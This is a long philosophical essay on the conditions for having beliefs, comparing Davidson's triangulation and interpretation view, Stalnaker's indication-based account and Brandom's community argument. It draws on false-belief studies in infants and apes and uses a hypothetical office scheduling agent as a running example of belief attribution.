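In "The Second Person", Davidson rejected Kripke's view that a speaker must use words as her neighbours do. All her words might differ from theirs, as long as she intends her neighbours to understand her and they can. Kripke's attributor compares a person's answers with her own, whereas Davidson's attributor has to find out what the person is responding to and allows for a good deal of eccentricity.

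Kripke treated machines differently from Crusoe. He held that when a calculator jams or wears out, whether it has made a mistake depends on what its designer meant it to compute. So when we say that the scheduling agent follows the rule "avoid double bookings", we may be taking its makers into our community rather than the agent.

### Being corrected and knowing that one was wrong

Steps 1 and 2 of Davidson's argument are open to an objection. In an example from Norman Malcolm, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog barks at the foot of the oak. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. If the dog then catches the scent and runs to the maple, it has corrected itself, and it doesn't seem to need the thought "I was wrong about the oak" to do that.

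Much simpler things can also correct themselves. If the office manager tells the scheduling agent that a booking is out of date, the agent deletes it, moves the meeting back and perhaps gives less weight to bookings from the same person. To do this, the agent needs a way to detect a mismatch and respond to it, but it doesn't need a concept of error.

Davidson would reply that we have described a change of state and called it a correction, since we, not the dog, noticed that its first response did not fit where the cat was. Marcia Cavell, who introduces Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), emphasises that he distinguished the discriminations animals need to get about from thought, which requires the idea of being mistaken by one's own standards. He also argued that the dog's supposed belief has no definite content. Nothing the dog does would show whether it believes that the cat went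 up the oak, up the oldest tree in sight, or up the same tree as last time, and it is doubtful that a dog has any general beliefs about trees.

The point about content is good, but it shows that the dog's belief is unlike ours, not that the dog must be able to think about beliefs to have one. A state can be wrong by a standard that its owner doesn't grasp. The drinks machine built for American quarters makes mistakes by its makers' standard, and a frog that snaps at a pellet makes one by the standard of what frogs need to eat. Davidson can insist that neither is a mistake by a standard the machine or the frog itself grasps. But if having a belief means being able to be wrong by a standard one grasps, then step 1 is a definition, and someone who thinks that dogs have beliefs need not accept it.

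A regress also seems to follow. If having a belief requires believing that one might be mistaken, that second belief seems to require a third, and it is hard to see how a child could acquire her first. Davidson held that beliefs come in large groups, so there is no first one, and that a developing child becomes a thinker by degrees. This avoids the regress but makes step 1 less exact, since a child who partly grasps the idea of a mistake presumably only partly has beliefs.

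The demand has a more modest version. Roskies, who asks whether creatures without language can have beliefs, distinguishes a robust concept of belief from a deflationary one, which requires only some grasp of objective truth. A child might know that "the ball is in the box" can be false without having any theory of what goes on in people's minds. This version makes the first two steps easier to accept but weakens step 3, because it is less obvious that one must interpret other people's speech to discover that things may not be as one expects.

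Davidson's method may explain why the steps seemed compelling to him. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how he studied the nature of belief by imagining a radical interpreter, who must work out what strangers mean and think without already knowing their language. The paper questions how much this starting point can support. Someone who can find out about beliefs only through speech will find beliefs only in speakers. Stalnaker rejected Davidson's programme and started from action instead.

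### What infants and apes know about false beliefs

If some creatures without language have the concept of belief, step 3 is false. Psychologists usually test for this concept by seeing whether a child or animal can predict what somebody with a false belief will do. In the task that Wimmer and Perner devised in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another. The child has to say where Maxi will look. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reviews the results. Children began to answer correctly between the ages of four and six, and none of the three-year-olds passed. A later meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues found that fewer than 20 per cent of children aged two and a half could solve such tasks, compared with about half of those aged three and a half.

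These results fit Davidson's view, especially since children with more advanced language do better. But the task depends on language, so a younger child may understand what Maxi thinks but not the question. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon therefore measured how long 15-month-olds looked at an event, assuming that infants look longer at what they don't expect. An actor hid a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without her seeing. When she had not seen it move, infants looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy was. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief.

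Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) recorded where 25-month-olds looked before an actor reached. A puppet bear hid a ball in a box, then took it away altogether while the actor was facing away, so the children could not succeed by looking at the ball's real location. They looked towards the box where the actor should have thought it was. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, found something similar in toddlers' preferences between two helpers. Toddlers preferred the helper who opened the box containing the toy someone wanted if the helpers had watched the toys move, but the one who opened the box where that toy used to be if the helpers had not seen the move.

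Studies of apes provide comparable evidence. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which someone in an ape suit moved an object while a man was away. In one experiment, 22 apes looked at either hiding place as the man returned, and 17 of them looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the object was.

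Step 3 would be in serious trouble if we took these findings at face value, but some of the most influential ones have not replicated. Kampis and colleagues, in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), tested 160 children of the original age and found no sign that they anticipated actions on the basis of beliefs. Even in the familiarisation trial, before anyone had a false belief, only 54 per cent of the children not excluded for other reasons correctly anticipated the actor's reach. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the method could not settle the question either way. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (2018), by Kulke and colleagues, reports a preregistered attempt to repeat four such tasks, only one of which replicated reliably. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) gave another version to 185 children at ages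 two, three and four, and the children's looking did not follow the false belief more often than chance at any age.

The largest study so far, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, addressed the easier question of whether people expect different actions from someone who has seen a crucial event and someone who has missed it. It tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in many laboratories. Researchers on both sides of the dispute took part and designed new animations, because so many children had failed to anticipate anything in the older ones. The adults clearly distinguished knowledge from ignorance. The toddlers did not do so in the way the researchers had predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from an agent's goal. The result leaves open whether toddlers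 lack the ability or just didn't show it in this task.

Even a positive result would have a less demanding explanation. Infants might have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, which predicts what Maxi will do without reference to his beliefs. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* (2022) discusses an earlier task in which children could move a mat to one of two boxes to show where they expected someone to go. Of the 47 children, 24 moved it to the box containing the object whether the person's belief was true or false. Some of the others may have used a rule connecting seeing with knowing.

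Davidson could adopt the less demanding explanation in every case and say that the infant discriminates between people who have seen the toy move and people who have not, just as the dog discriminates between cats and squirrels, and that neither the infant nor the dog has a belief. This reply is consistent, but if Davidson may describe any pattern of looking as discrimination, no pattern could count against step 3. The step would then rest on his inability to think of another source for the concept.

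The failed replications also help Davidson less than they might seem to. If two-year-olds lack the concept of belief, then by steps 1 and 2 a two-year-old who says "ball in box" and goes to fetch it does not believe that the ball is in the box. This is harder to accept for three-year-olds, who hold conversations even though most of them fail the Maxi task. Zimmer found that children of 27 months already distinguish "know" from "think", preferring the speaker who sounds certain. Davidson can say that such children are partly thinkers, but most people would find it easier to say that they have beliefs and don't yet understand other people's very well.

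### Davidson on Turing's test

Davidson discussed computers in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation". Neither rules out a thinking machine. He remarks that he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers, or be greatly surprised, if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. For Davidson, whether a machine thinks depends on how it is connected to the world.

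In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. He predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute interview. Davidson thought this prediction was probably right. But he dropped the comparison with a person, because a machine might fool the interrogator with a clever trick, without thinking, and a machine that did think might be easy to tell from a person. In his version, the interrogator questions only one object and must decide whether it thinks.

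If the machine answers in perfect English and seems well informed, the interrogator may conclude that thought lies behind the answers, but the thought could be the programmer's. The programmer may have connected the words with things in the world and then given the machine only connections between words. To find out whether the machine itself means anything, the interrogator must find out what in the world its words depend on, and the screen hides this from her. Davidson thinks Turing let the interrogator see too little of the machine's behaviour, whereas the usual complaint is that Turing looked only at behaviour. She needs to watch the machine dealing with objects that she can see too, which is triangulation again.

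She also needs to know something about its past. Davidson imagines someone who says "That's a dog" on meeting a dog but has previously met only *cogs*, creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't. His word "dog" applies to cogs, so he is mistaken, although an observer would notice nothing wrong. A computer with a camera, programmed to produce "That's a dog" at the right moments, may never have encountered a dog. In that case, Davidson says, we have no reason to think it means anything by the words.

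Davidson also requires that a thought belong to a network of other thoughts. A computer can supply the information that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. The information is represented in the computer without the computer having it. Similarly, Davidson thinks a computer plays chess only metaphorically, because playing requires wanting to win, which in turn requires a general idea of winning and other desires that compete with this one. He can accept the predictions of Dennett's chess player and still dispute that they make her attributions true.

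On this account, the scheduling agent represents the information that the room is taken at nine but does not believe it. Its states depend on calendar entries that people connected with rooms. A door sensor and a microphone would give it some contact with meetings. After some months of dealing with rooms alongside people who could see the same rooms, it would have roughly the right kind of history. It would still need to know much more, for instance that people attend meetings and can't be in two places at once. Davidson does not specify how much knowledge would be enough.

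Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and produces, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. The duplicate greets his friends and seems to answer questions in English, but he holds that it has no thoughts because it has never encountered the things it appears to talk about. Nobody talking to it would notice anything missing. This demand for a history is therefore hard to reconcile with his view that a human interpreter's powers are the only test of thought, unless the interpreter also knows where the duplicate came from. Copied software raises a similar question. If the firm copies its experienced agent to a second office, the copy has never dealt with a room, but its states trace back to rooms through the original. The copy may therefore meet Davidson's requirement that a thought about stars or squid trace back causally to samples, but it has not itself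 learned from dealings with the world, which he also requires of an artefact.

A sensor and a history would not satisfy the argument from error either. When someone tells the agent that the room is free after all, the agent would have to understand that it had been wrong. According to step 3, it could do so only if it already interpreted what the people in the office were saying.

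## Stalnaker on what beliefs are and how we attribute them to others, 1984 to 2014

For Davidson, a creature has beliefs only if it interprets what others say. Robert Stalnaker started instead from what creatures do. In *Inquiry* (1984), he contrasted two pictures of what a thinker is. On the *linguistic picture*, thinkers are essentially speakers, and their beliefs represent the world because they resemble sentences or have some other connection with them. On the *pragmatic picture*, which Stalnaker defended, thinkers are essentially agents, and beliefs and desires are first of all states that explain action. (Brandom later borrowed the contrast to defend a version of the linguistic picture.)

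In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) describes several forms of the linguistic picture, which treat thought as speech turned inwards, as a disposition to speak, or as sentences in a language of the brain. He grants that thinkers without language would be very different from us in what they thought about and how, but he sees no reason to deny that they would have thoughts.

### Belief and desire as dispositions to act

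*Inquiry* defines belief and desire in terms of each other, in definitions that Jason Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality* (2010). An agent *desires* that P when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if its beliefs were true. It *believes* that P when it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires if P and its other beliefs were true. So if the scheduling agent believes that the room is taken at nine and wants to avoid a clash, it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to avoid one if the room were taken, such as moving the meeting.

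Stalnaker takes a proposition to be a set of *possible worlds*, or ways things might be. The proposition that the room is taken at nine is the set of worlds in which somebody is using it at nine. If B is the set of worlds compatible with everything the agent believes, the agent believes a proposition P when every world in B is also in P (B ⊆ P).

He chose this kind of content because an agent deciding what to do has to distinguish between alternatives, but can represent them in any form. Suppose Angus wants to go from Edinburgh to either London or Liverpool, whichever is closer, and he goes to Liverpool. We say he believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, and Stalnaker points out that we would still say so if we learned that Angus had consulted a mental map rather than a mental sentence. Similarly, the scheduling agent could believe that the room is taken even if its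 memory held only a resource number and a span of time.

### Two descriptions that predict the same move

These definitions don't yet settle what an agent believes. Suppose the scheduling agent moves a meeting from nine to ten. We would naturally say that it believes the room is taken at nine and free at ten, and that it wants to avoid a clash. But we could also say that it believes the room is free at nine and taken at ten, and that it wants a clash. If those beliefs were true, moving the meeting to ten would cause the clash it wanted. Both descriptions satisfy the definitions and predict the same move.

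Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because whatever the calendar looks like, we can swap "free" and "taken" in all the agent's beliefs, reverse its desire and make the same predictions. For example, if the room is booked all day, an agent that wants no clash won't schedule the meeting. An agent that wants a clash but believes the room is free all day has no reason to schedule it either.

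Dennett would reject the reversed description because he attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, most of which are true. Stalnaker thought that something about the agent's connection with its surroundings should rule out that description.

### Indication

Stalnaker's solution was to look at the causes of the agent's states. A state *indicates* that P if, under optimal conditions, the agent is in that state only if P, and is in it because P or because of something that entails P. The rings of a tree indicate its age in this sense.

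When the calendar is up to date and the agent's connection to it works, the agent enters the state that makes it avoid nine o'clock only if the room is taken at nine. It enters that state because, say, the finance team has the room, which entails that the room is taken. So the state indicates that the room is taken. Since nothing in the agent indicates under these conditions that the room is free, we can reject the reversed beliefs. We can then use the definition of desire to identify the agent's goal as preventing clashes, because moving a meeting away from a taken room tends to prevent them.

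Stalnaker's reference to optimal conditions allows for mistaken beliefs. Jeff Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, explains why by considering a simpler theory, on which an agent believes P if it is in some state because P. Suppose a colleague cancels her meeting but forgets to delete the booking. The room is free, but the agent enters the same state as it would if the meeting were going ahead. Since either a real meeting or a forgotten booking can cause that state, the simpler theory implies that the agent believes "the room is taken or somebody forgot to delete a booking", which is true. On Stalnaker's theory, the agent falsely believes that the room is taken, because only a real meeting would cause the state if everything were working properly.

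Something can indicate facts about its surroundings without believing them. Stalnaker gives the example of a bald head so shiny that it reflects its surroundings, and Speaks adds the example of a pavement, whose temperature indicates that of the air above it. Neither the head nor the pavement uses what it indicates to satisfy a desire. In 1990 Stalnaker presented indication and a suitable connection with action as necessary for belief, but didn't claim they were sufficient. He therefore needn't count a thermostat as a believer, even if it meets both conditions in a rudimentary way.

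Neither condition mentions other thinkers, which is typical of causal theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. People gave the percent sign and the red octagon of a stop sign their meanings by collective arrangement, but causal theorists try to explain how thoughts can have content without one.

Speaks doubts that indication can settle what an agent believes. Suppose, for example, that a bald baseball player is running towards the fence with his glove outstretched. A state of his brain indicates that the ball will land near the fence, but the ball is about to hit him, as the reflection on his head indicates. We could say that he believes the ball will land near the fence and wants to catch it, or that he believes it is about to hit his head and wants it to.

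Stalnaker could rule out the reflection by requiring that a belief help to cause the action. But in another of Speaks's examples, a man looks for air conditioning partly because of his skin temperature, which indicates that the air is at exactly 97.6 degrees Fahrenheit, though he believes only that it is hot. These examples show that Stalnaker needs a better account of which indicating states are beliefs. However, they don't bring back the reversed description of the scheduling agent, which would require a state indicating the opposite of what the calendar shows.

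### What the attributor supplies

The office manager says the agent believes that the room is taken, while the maintenance engineer says it believes that resource 14 is blocked. We can use Stalnaker's account of attribution in *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008), which Bozickovic discusses in *Anti-Individualism and Transparency*, to decide whether both reports describe a belief with the same content. On this account, thinkers can make their actions depend on how the world is, and are disposed to make them depend on how they take it to be. An attributor describes a thinker by choosing a range of alternative possibilities and saying which of them fit the world as the thinker takes it to be. The attributor describes these possibilities using things and properties in the actual world, such as rooms and meetings.

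There are three possibilities to compare. In the first, people are meeting in the room and the calendar row is blocked. In the second, the room is empty and the row is clear. In the third, the room is empty but a cleaner has blocked the row. The manager never thinks about cleaners, so he leaves out the third. In the two he considers, "the room is taken" and "resource 14 is blocked" are true in exactly the same case, so the two reports attribute the same content. The engineer considers all three. Across these, the reports differ in content, and hers is more accurate because the agent would be in the same state if a cleaner had blocked the row.

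According to Bozickovic, Stalnaker concludes that a thought has no single content independent of anyone's interests, and that whether a description of a thinker's world is correct may depend on the attributor's context. In a note to *Responses* (2007), Stalnaker says he would prefer to think of "worlds" as the cells of a partition fine enough to make the distinctions that matter for the purpose at hand. This is a strong form of the dependence claim, but it doesn't make the agent's state depend on the attributor, since the state would vary with the calendar in the same way if nobody described it.

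The attributor also cannot choose just any range of possibilities. Suppose a woman looking at a harbour sees the bow of an aircraft carrier to the left of a building and the stern of a British ship to the right. She takes them for one ship and concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. If we describe her thoughts using possibilities in which there are two ships, she seems to have made an error in logic. Stalnaker instead credits her with the presupposition that this ship is that one, and describes her reasoning within the possibilities where it is true, so that her mistake is about the ships rather than in her logic. She can presuppose this without ever having considered whether there were two ships, because we presuppose many things simply by failing to notice possibilities in which they are false.

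Belief reports also depend on the conversation in which people make them. The manager may tell the engineer "It thinks 4B is taken" when both know that 4B is free. Their own conversation then leaves open no possibility in which 4B is taken. In "Semantics for Belief" and "Belief Attribution and Context", Stalnaker therefore proposes that they interpret the words after "thinks" relative to a *derived context*, the possibilities compatible with what they take the agent to believe. Stanley finds it hard to see how this would work when the believer speaks a language that the people making the report don't know, and the scheduling agent may speak no language at all.

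Stalnaker never fully connected his theory of belief states with a theory of belief reports. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* tries to connect the two, using a case from John Perry in which an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in a library. Lingens knows that he is hungry, but not that Lingens is hungry, since for all he knows he is somebody else. The paper adds the simplest treatment of names to Stalnaker's models and gets both of these results. But the combination violates principles that Stalnaker accepts, including that somebody who knows something knows that he knows it.

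### Is recognition a condition?

Stalnaker does not make recognition of the subject a condition of having beliefs or of attributing them in any of these works. But he defines belief and desire as states of a potentially rational agent, so he accepts the weak form of the treatment claim, on which the attributor assumes that the subject acts sensibly given its beliefs and desires. His definitions do not require the attributor to ask the subject for reasons or hold it to what it says.

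In his reply to Davidson, Stalnaker imagines Martians who hatch long after their parents have died and never meet another of their kind. They observe, calculate, experiment and form hypotheses about their surroundings and even about their own thoughts. They have excellent memories, so they write nothing down, and they have nobody to talk to. Stalnaker thinks it implausible that they have no beliefs. If somebody insists on reserving the word "belief" for speakers, he is willing to call the Martians' states "schmeliefs", but he finds it hard to deny that these states carry information about the world.

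Stalnaker concedes that language may be involved in anything whose states are rich and powerful enough to be called beliefs. But that language could be one in which a Martian thinks, so the concession doesn't give the Martian a community.

We can interpret the attributor's role in two ways. The modest interpretation is that the attributor's community affects only how people describe a thinker, by providing the concepts and alternatives they use. A more ambitious one is that attributing content to a subject places it among those with whom we share a world. Some of Stalnaker's writing favours the ambitious interpretation. He says that attributors use actual things to describe a thinker's possibilities, and in *Inquiry* he even called possible worlds abstractions from the dispositions of rational agents. If they are, content itself would depend on what rational agents do.

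But Stalnaker later withdrew the remark about possible worlds. Stanley quotes him in 2007 as wishing to "emphatically retract" it, because he had come to think that possible worlds exist independently of rational activities. His account still uses actual things to describe content, but this requires only that the subject share our surroundings.

An example from Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Stalnaker against internalism*, shows how little that requires. Two microbes of the same kind, Oscar and Twoscar, live in separate dishes, Oscar on glucose and Twoscar on fructose. On Stalnaker's account, we can say that Oscar needs there to be glucose in its dish and that its thriving indicates that there is. Twoscar's thriving indicates fructose. We describe the microbes by relating them to sugars in our shared world, and we don't expect them to have reasons. Stalnaker defended describing more complex creatures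 this way in "On What's in the Head", arguing that a thinker's surroundings help to fix the contents of its thoughts. Like Oscar and Twoscar, the scheduling agent in the office and the same program at the firm with delivery vans are the same kind of system in different surroundings.

Schwarz thinks it would explain more to say that both microbes need a simple sugar, since each would do equally well in the other's dish. He adds that one could describe them this way, rather than by the particular sugars around them, and still let the attributor's context determine which alternative situations count. The more modest interpretation therefore fits Stalnaker's texts better, and it does not support the community claim.

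### Common ground

Recognition does matter in Stalnaker's theory of conversation. When two people talk, the things they jointly take for granted are their *common ground*, and the worlds compatible with these make up the *context set*. If the manager tells the engineer that the room is taken and she doesn't object, they discard the worlds in which it is free. Something belongs to the common ground only if each of them accepts it, accepts that the other accepts it, and so on without end. Accepting something doesn't require believing it, so the engineer may go along with the manager's claim for the sake of the conversation while privately doubting it.

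People can have common ground only if they attribute attitudes to one another, including attitudes about each other's attitudes. They must also expect their listeners to understand them. *Stalnaker on Reinterpreting Assertions*, by Schwarz, quotes a passage in which Stalnaker treats this as a norm of conversation. This comes close to recognition, although Stalnaker doesn't require speakers to be ready to give one another reasons. He also criticised David Lewis's comparison of conversation to a game with a scoreboard because he thought it made conversation too much a matter of rules.

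Craige Roberts, reviewing Stalnaker's *Context* (2014), explains that common ground also depends on how the participants identify each other. In an example from Mark Richard, a woman in a phone booth is talking to a man on the phone. She can see a man waving at her, and neither she nor the man on the phone realises that he is the one waving. She tells him that the man waving at her thinks she is in danger, but that he surely doesn't. He agrees that he doesn't. Both seem to be telling the truth, even though they are talking about one man's beliefs. Stalnaker explains this by saying that she identifies him in two ways, as the man on the phone and as the man waving, and that these are two different men in the world as she takes it to be.

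The story also shows that we can attribute a belief to someone without being in conversation with them. As far as the woman knows, she isn't talking to the man who is waving, but she still attributes a belief to him. When the manager and engineer discuss what the scheduling agent believes, they need common ground with each other but not with the agent. The solitary Martian has no common ground with anyone, but on Stalnaker's account it can still have beliefs. So mutual recognition is necessary for conversation but not for having beliefs.

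### Do optimal conditions presuppose content?

Stalnaker wanted to explain how physical things can have contents without assuming any contents in the explanation. But we may not be able to say what the optimal conditions are without mentioning beliefs. Stanley cites an example from Barry Loewer. Somebody who thinks the earth is 6,000 years old won't reliably form true beliefs about the ages of fossils, so the optimal conditions for judging a fossil's age include having some beliefs and lacking others. Speaks adds that optimal conditions must exclude illusions, and that an illusion seems to be an experience that misrepresents the world.

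Stalnaker held that which conditions are relevant is an empirical question, and that answering it is part of explaining what a particular organism can and can't do. This is reasonable for simple cases, since an engineer can describe the light and distance at which a camera works without mentioning beliefs. But no one has done the same for beliefs about fossils, and until someone does, Stalnaker's explanation is incomplete.

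The circularity is more serious for that explanation than for his view of other thinkers. The beliefs needed for judging a fossil's age are the judge's own, and nobody else has to attribute them to her. The scheduling agent's states, by contrast, depend on rooms only as long as people enter the bookings they mean to keep and delete the ones they cancel, so its optimal conditions involve other people's beliefs and intentions. Because the contents of those beliefs and intentions help explain what the agent's states are about, the states have derived content on the usual definition. The office manager may learn from the same calendar that the room is taken, but he can also look through the door.

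Speaks raises another objection, the conjunction problem. Under optimal conditions, the agent is in its state because the room is taken *and* its connection to the calendar works, since without the connection it wouldn't have entered the state. So the state also indicates that the connection works. It seems to follow that whenever the agent believes anything, it believes that its connection works. We could avoid this by stipulating that such background conditions are never part of a belief's content, but then the agent couldn't believe that its connection works even after testing it.

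Stalnaker could use his account of attribution to reply. While the attributor considers only worlds in which the connection works, "the room is taken" and "the room is taken and the connection works" pick out the same worlds, so the agent has no extra belief. Once somebody asks about the connection, the attributor has to consider worlds in which it fails. But this reply makes content depend even more on the attributor, whose interests now help determine which conditions are optimal.

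Another example is a man who falsely believes that his brain is made of silicon. To have this belief, he must be in a state that, under optimal conditions, he would be in because his brain were made of silicon. But the state is a state of a living brain, and Speaks argues that it couldn't exist in a silicon one. The objection is less troubling for software, because engineers identify a program's states by their place in the program and can move the program to different hardware.

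### Coarse contents

If propositions are sets of possible worlds, any two that are true in the same worlds are the same proposition. Mathematical truths are true in every world, so they are all the same proposition, and anyone who has any beliefs believes it. This is a problem for attributing beliefs to anything that calculates. For example, whether forty meetings of given lengths fit into five rooms in one day is a mathematical question. If they do fit, Stalnaker's theory seems to imply that the scheduling agent believed so before it started working out a timetable.

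Stalnaker knew that such examples counted against him, but thought he had an argument for accepting the result. If two propositions are true in the same possible worlds, a state that indicates one also indicates the other. And agents deciding what to do only need to distinguish between possibilities, however they represent them.

Stanley attacks the argument about action with an example from Hartry Field. In the example, we offer $1,000 to somebody who knows little mathematics. In one case he must produce a map that needs more than four colours under the usual rules, and in the other he must divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts using only a straight edge and compass. Both tasks are impossible, so in each case the set of possible worlds in which he succeeds is empty. On Stalnaker's theory he therefore has the same desire in both cases, but he will behave very differently. To explain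 the difference, we seem to need contents finer than sets of possible worlds. We could say that he himself regards the map as possible, but this already attributes an attitude to him, and Stalnaker wanted to explain attitudes without presupposing them.

Stalnaker replies that the missing information is often about words or other representations. If O'Leary doesn't believe that all woodchucks are groundhogs, he lacks information about what "woodchuck" or "groundhog" means. Stalnaker also imagines a community that counts in base eight, where "one hundred" means 64. A child there says, "Twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred." In our notation this is 22 × 64 = 1,408, but saying that the child believes this equation would be misleading, because the child's belief is partly about the notation. Stalnaker adds that someone may believe P and believe Q without combining them, and so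 may fail to believe what follows only from both.

Speaks replies with the example of Fermat's last theorem. A student who understands the sentence stating the theorem presumably knows what it means. Since the theorem is true in every world, the sentence cannot have this meaning without being true. The student must therefore believe that the sentence is true, and there aren't two beliefs to keep apart. The encyclopedia article *Propositional Attitudes* takes Speaks and Mark Richard to have rebutted Stalnaker's suggestions. Stanley is more sympathetic on this point and argues that Stalnaker would deny that the student fully grasps the sentence's meaning. But he also points out that the appeal to words is convincing only if we already have good reason to think that contents are sets of worlds, and Field's example undermines that reason.

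Field's example is hard to answer, and it suggests that how an agent represents a possibility can affect what it does. This concedes something to the linguistic picture, but not to the community claim. A solitary Martian may have worked out that seventeen is prime without proving that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. It never speaks to anyone, so the difference between what it believes and what it doesn't can't be a difference in its public speech.

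### Beliefs that depend on a public language

Speaks also argues that some beliefs depend on the language of the believer's community. He starts from the principle that anyone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes what it means. In his example, Bob thinks that "president" is a hereditary title and that Franklin Pierce was a nineteenth-century baseball player. A friend he trusts tells him that Pierce was the 14th president of the United States. Bob accepts this and so comes to believe it, despite his confusions. Bob* is physically just like Bob but lives in a community where "president" also applies to vice-presidents, so when he accepts the same sentence, he acquires a different belief. But because the two are physically alike, the same things would cause their states under optimal conditions, so Stalnaker's theory seems to give them the same belief.

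Stalnaker had already discussed a similar case, in which somebody tells him that Balzac was married in Berdichev, a place he has never heard of. Under normal conditions people say what is true, and he wouldn't have accepted the sentence if nobody had said it, so his state carries the information that Balzac was married there. If his informant had used "Berdichev" as a name for Novokuznetsk, the same internal state would have been a belief about Novokuznetsk. Stalnaker can therefore say that Bob and Bob* have different beliefs because their friends' words connect them with different facts. He can also say that the content doesn't require language, since Balzac's wife could believe the same thing without relying on anyone's words.

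Speaks objects that this explains belief by the meanings of words, whereas philosophers who put thought before language want to explain meaning by belief. Stalnaker could trace the connection further back, through Bob's friend and the friend's teachers to people who dealt with presidents at first hand. Their beliefs would help to explain what the word means, and Bob would get his content by relying on them. Speaks doubts that we can explain such reliance without mentioning public meanings. He cites Tyler Burge's example of someone who believes sofas are works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. She has thoughts about sofas even though she thinks everybody else is wrong about them and won't accept correction. This is a problem for anyone who thinks we get such contents by deferring to others, but less of a problem for Stalnaker, who needs only that her states depend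 on sofas, whether she has seen them herself or learned of them from other people.

Even if Speaks is right about Bob, the community claim doesn't follow. Bob needs neighbours whose words have meanings, but they needn't treat him as a thinker. He could have acquired the same belief by overhearing his friend through a wall. The watcher on the hillside could also acquire it by overhearing if she had learned the villagers' language, and perhaps a language model could acquire it from what people have written. Speaks counts perception and action among the foundations of belief, and he refers to an agent's linguistic community "if any", which allows for believers who have none.

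## Brandom's argument that only communities have content of their own, 1994

Stalnaker's solitary Martian has beliefs because of how it acts and what its states indicate, whether or not anyone interprets it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom started from an idea closer to Dennett's, that we must explain what it is to treat somebody as having a belief before we can explain what it is to have one. This raises a question about the people who treat others as having beliefs, and Brandom's answer is the best-known argument for the community claim.

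### The regress of interpreters

Suppose a system has a belief if and only if it would be right to treat the system as having it. An office manager treats a scheduling agent as believing that a room is taken, and he is right to because this lets him predict what the agent will do. But to treat it this way, he seems to need beliefs himself, including one about what the agent believes. On the same account, he has those beliefs only if it would be right to treat *him* as having them. Whoever treats him this way needs beliefs too, so we never reach a belief that we can explain without mentioning another.

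John Searle, who denied that a computer could understand anything just by running a program, thought the regress had to stop at content that no observer supplies. We can say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but this is only a convenient way of talking, available only to somebody whose own states already have content. He concluded that some content is intrinsic, and that brains produce it much as stomachs digest food.

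Brandom agreed that content can't always come from an outside interpreter. But he rejected the assumption that treating somebody as having a belief must itself be a belief, because it can also be something people do. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century practice of joining the army by accepting a shilling from a recruiting officer. Some men took the coin in a tavern without knowing what it meant, but they were still committed to serve, because a court martial would punish them if they went home. Brandom also imagines a much simpler community, whose members beat anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. They treat the leaf as a licence to enter, though they may have no word for one.

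Brandom makes his argument partly in the first chapter of the book and partly in the third. In outline:

1. Having a belief is a kind of standing, like being committed to serve in the army, and a creature has it only if it would be proper to treat the creature as having it.
2. If treating somebody as having this standing always required a belief, either the regress would never end or Searle would be right about intrinsic content.
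3. But people can treat one another as having it through what they do.
4. So the members of a group can give contents to one another's states without help from outside.
5. Only an outsider can treat a solitary creature as having beliefs, so the contents of its states derive from that outsider.

Brandom concludes that "only communities, not individuals, can be interpreted as having original intentionality", where "intentionality" means having content. "Interpreted" allows for an outsider who interprets the whole community. The first four steps show at most that communities *can* have original content, so "only" depends on the fifth. The fourth step also needs more than the hut example, because the people in it give each other permissions but never say anything true or false.

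### Keeping score

Brandom gets from permissions to propositions by describing what people do when they make claims. Someone who asserts that room 4B is taken at nine *commits* herself to that claim. She has to accept what follows from it and give a reason for it if challenged. She is *entitled* to the claim if she has a good reason for it or got it from someone who does. Someone who guesses is committed to the claim without being entitled to it, while someone who has read the calendar but hasn't thought about 4B may be entitled to it without being committed.

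Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, calls two claims *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "4B is taken at nine" and "4B is free at nine". He also distinguishes three kinds of inference:

- Some preserve commitment. If you are committed to the claim that the finance team has 4B from nine to ten, you are committed to its not being free at half past nine.
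- Others preserve only entitlement. A booking in the calendar usually entitles you to say that the room is taken, but doesn't commit you to it.
- In the third kind, everything incompatible with the conclusion is also incompatible with the premise. Brandom uses these to explain inferences that would still hold if things were different.

For Brandom, a claim gets its content from its place in this network, which includes perception and action as well as steps from one sentence to another. We can call a room "taken" because we see people through the glass door, and we may then walk off to find another. Brandom imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever they associate with death. Their word for white would mean something slightly different from ours, even if they applied it to all the same things.

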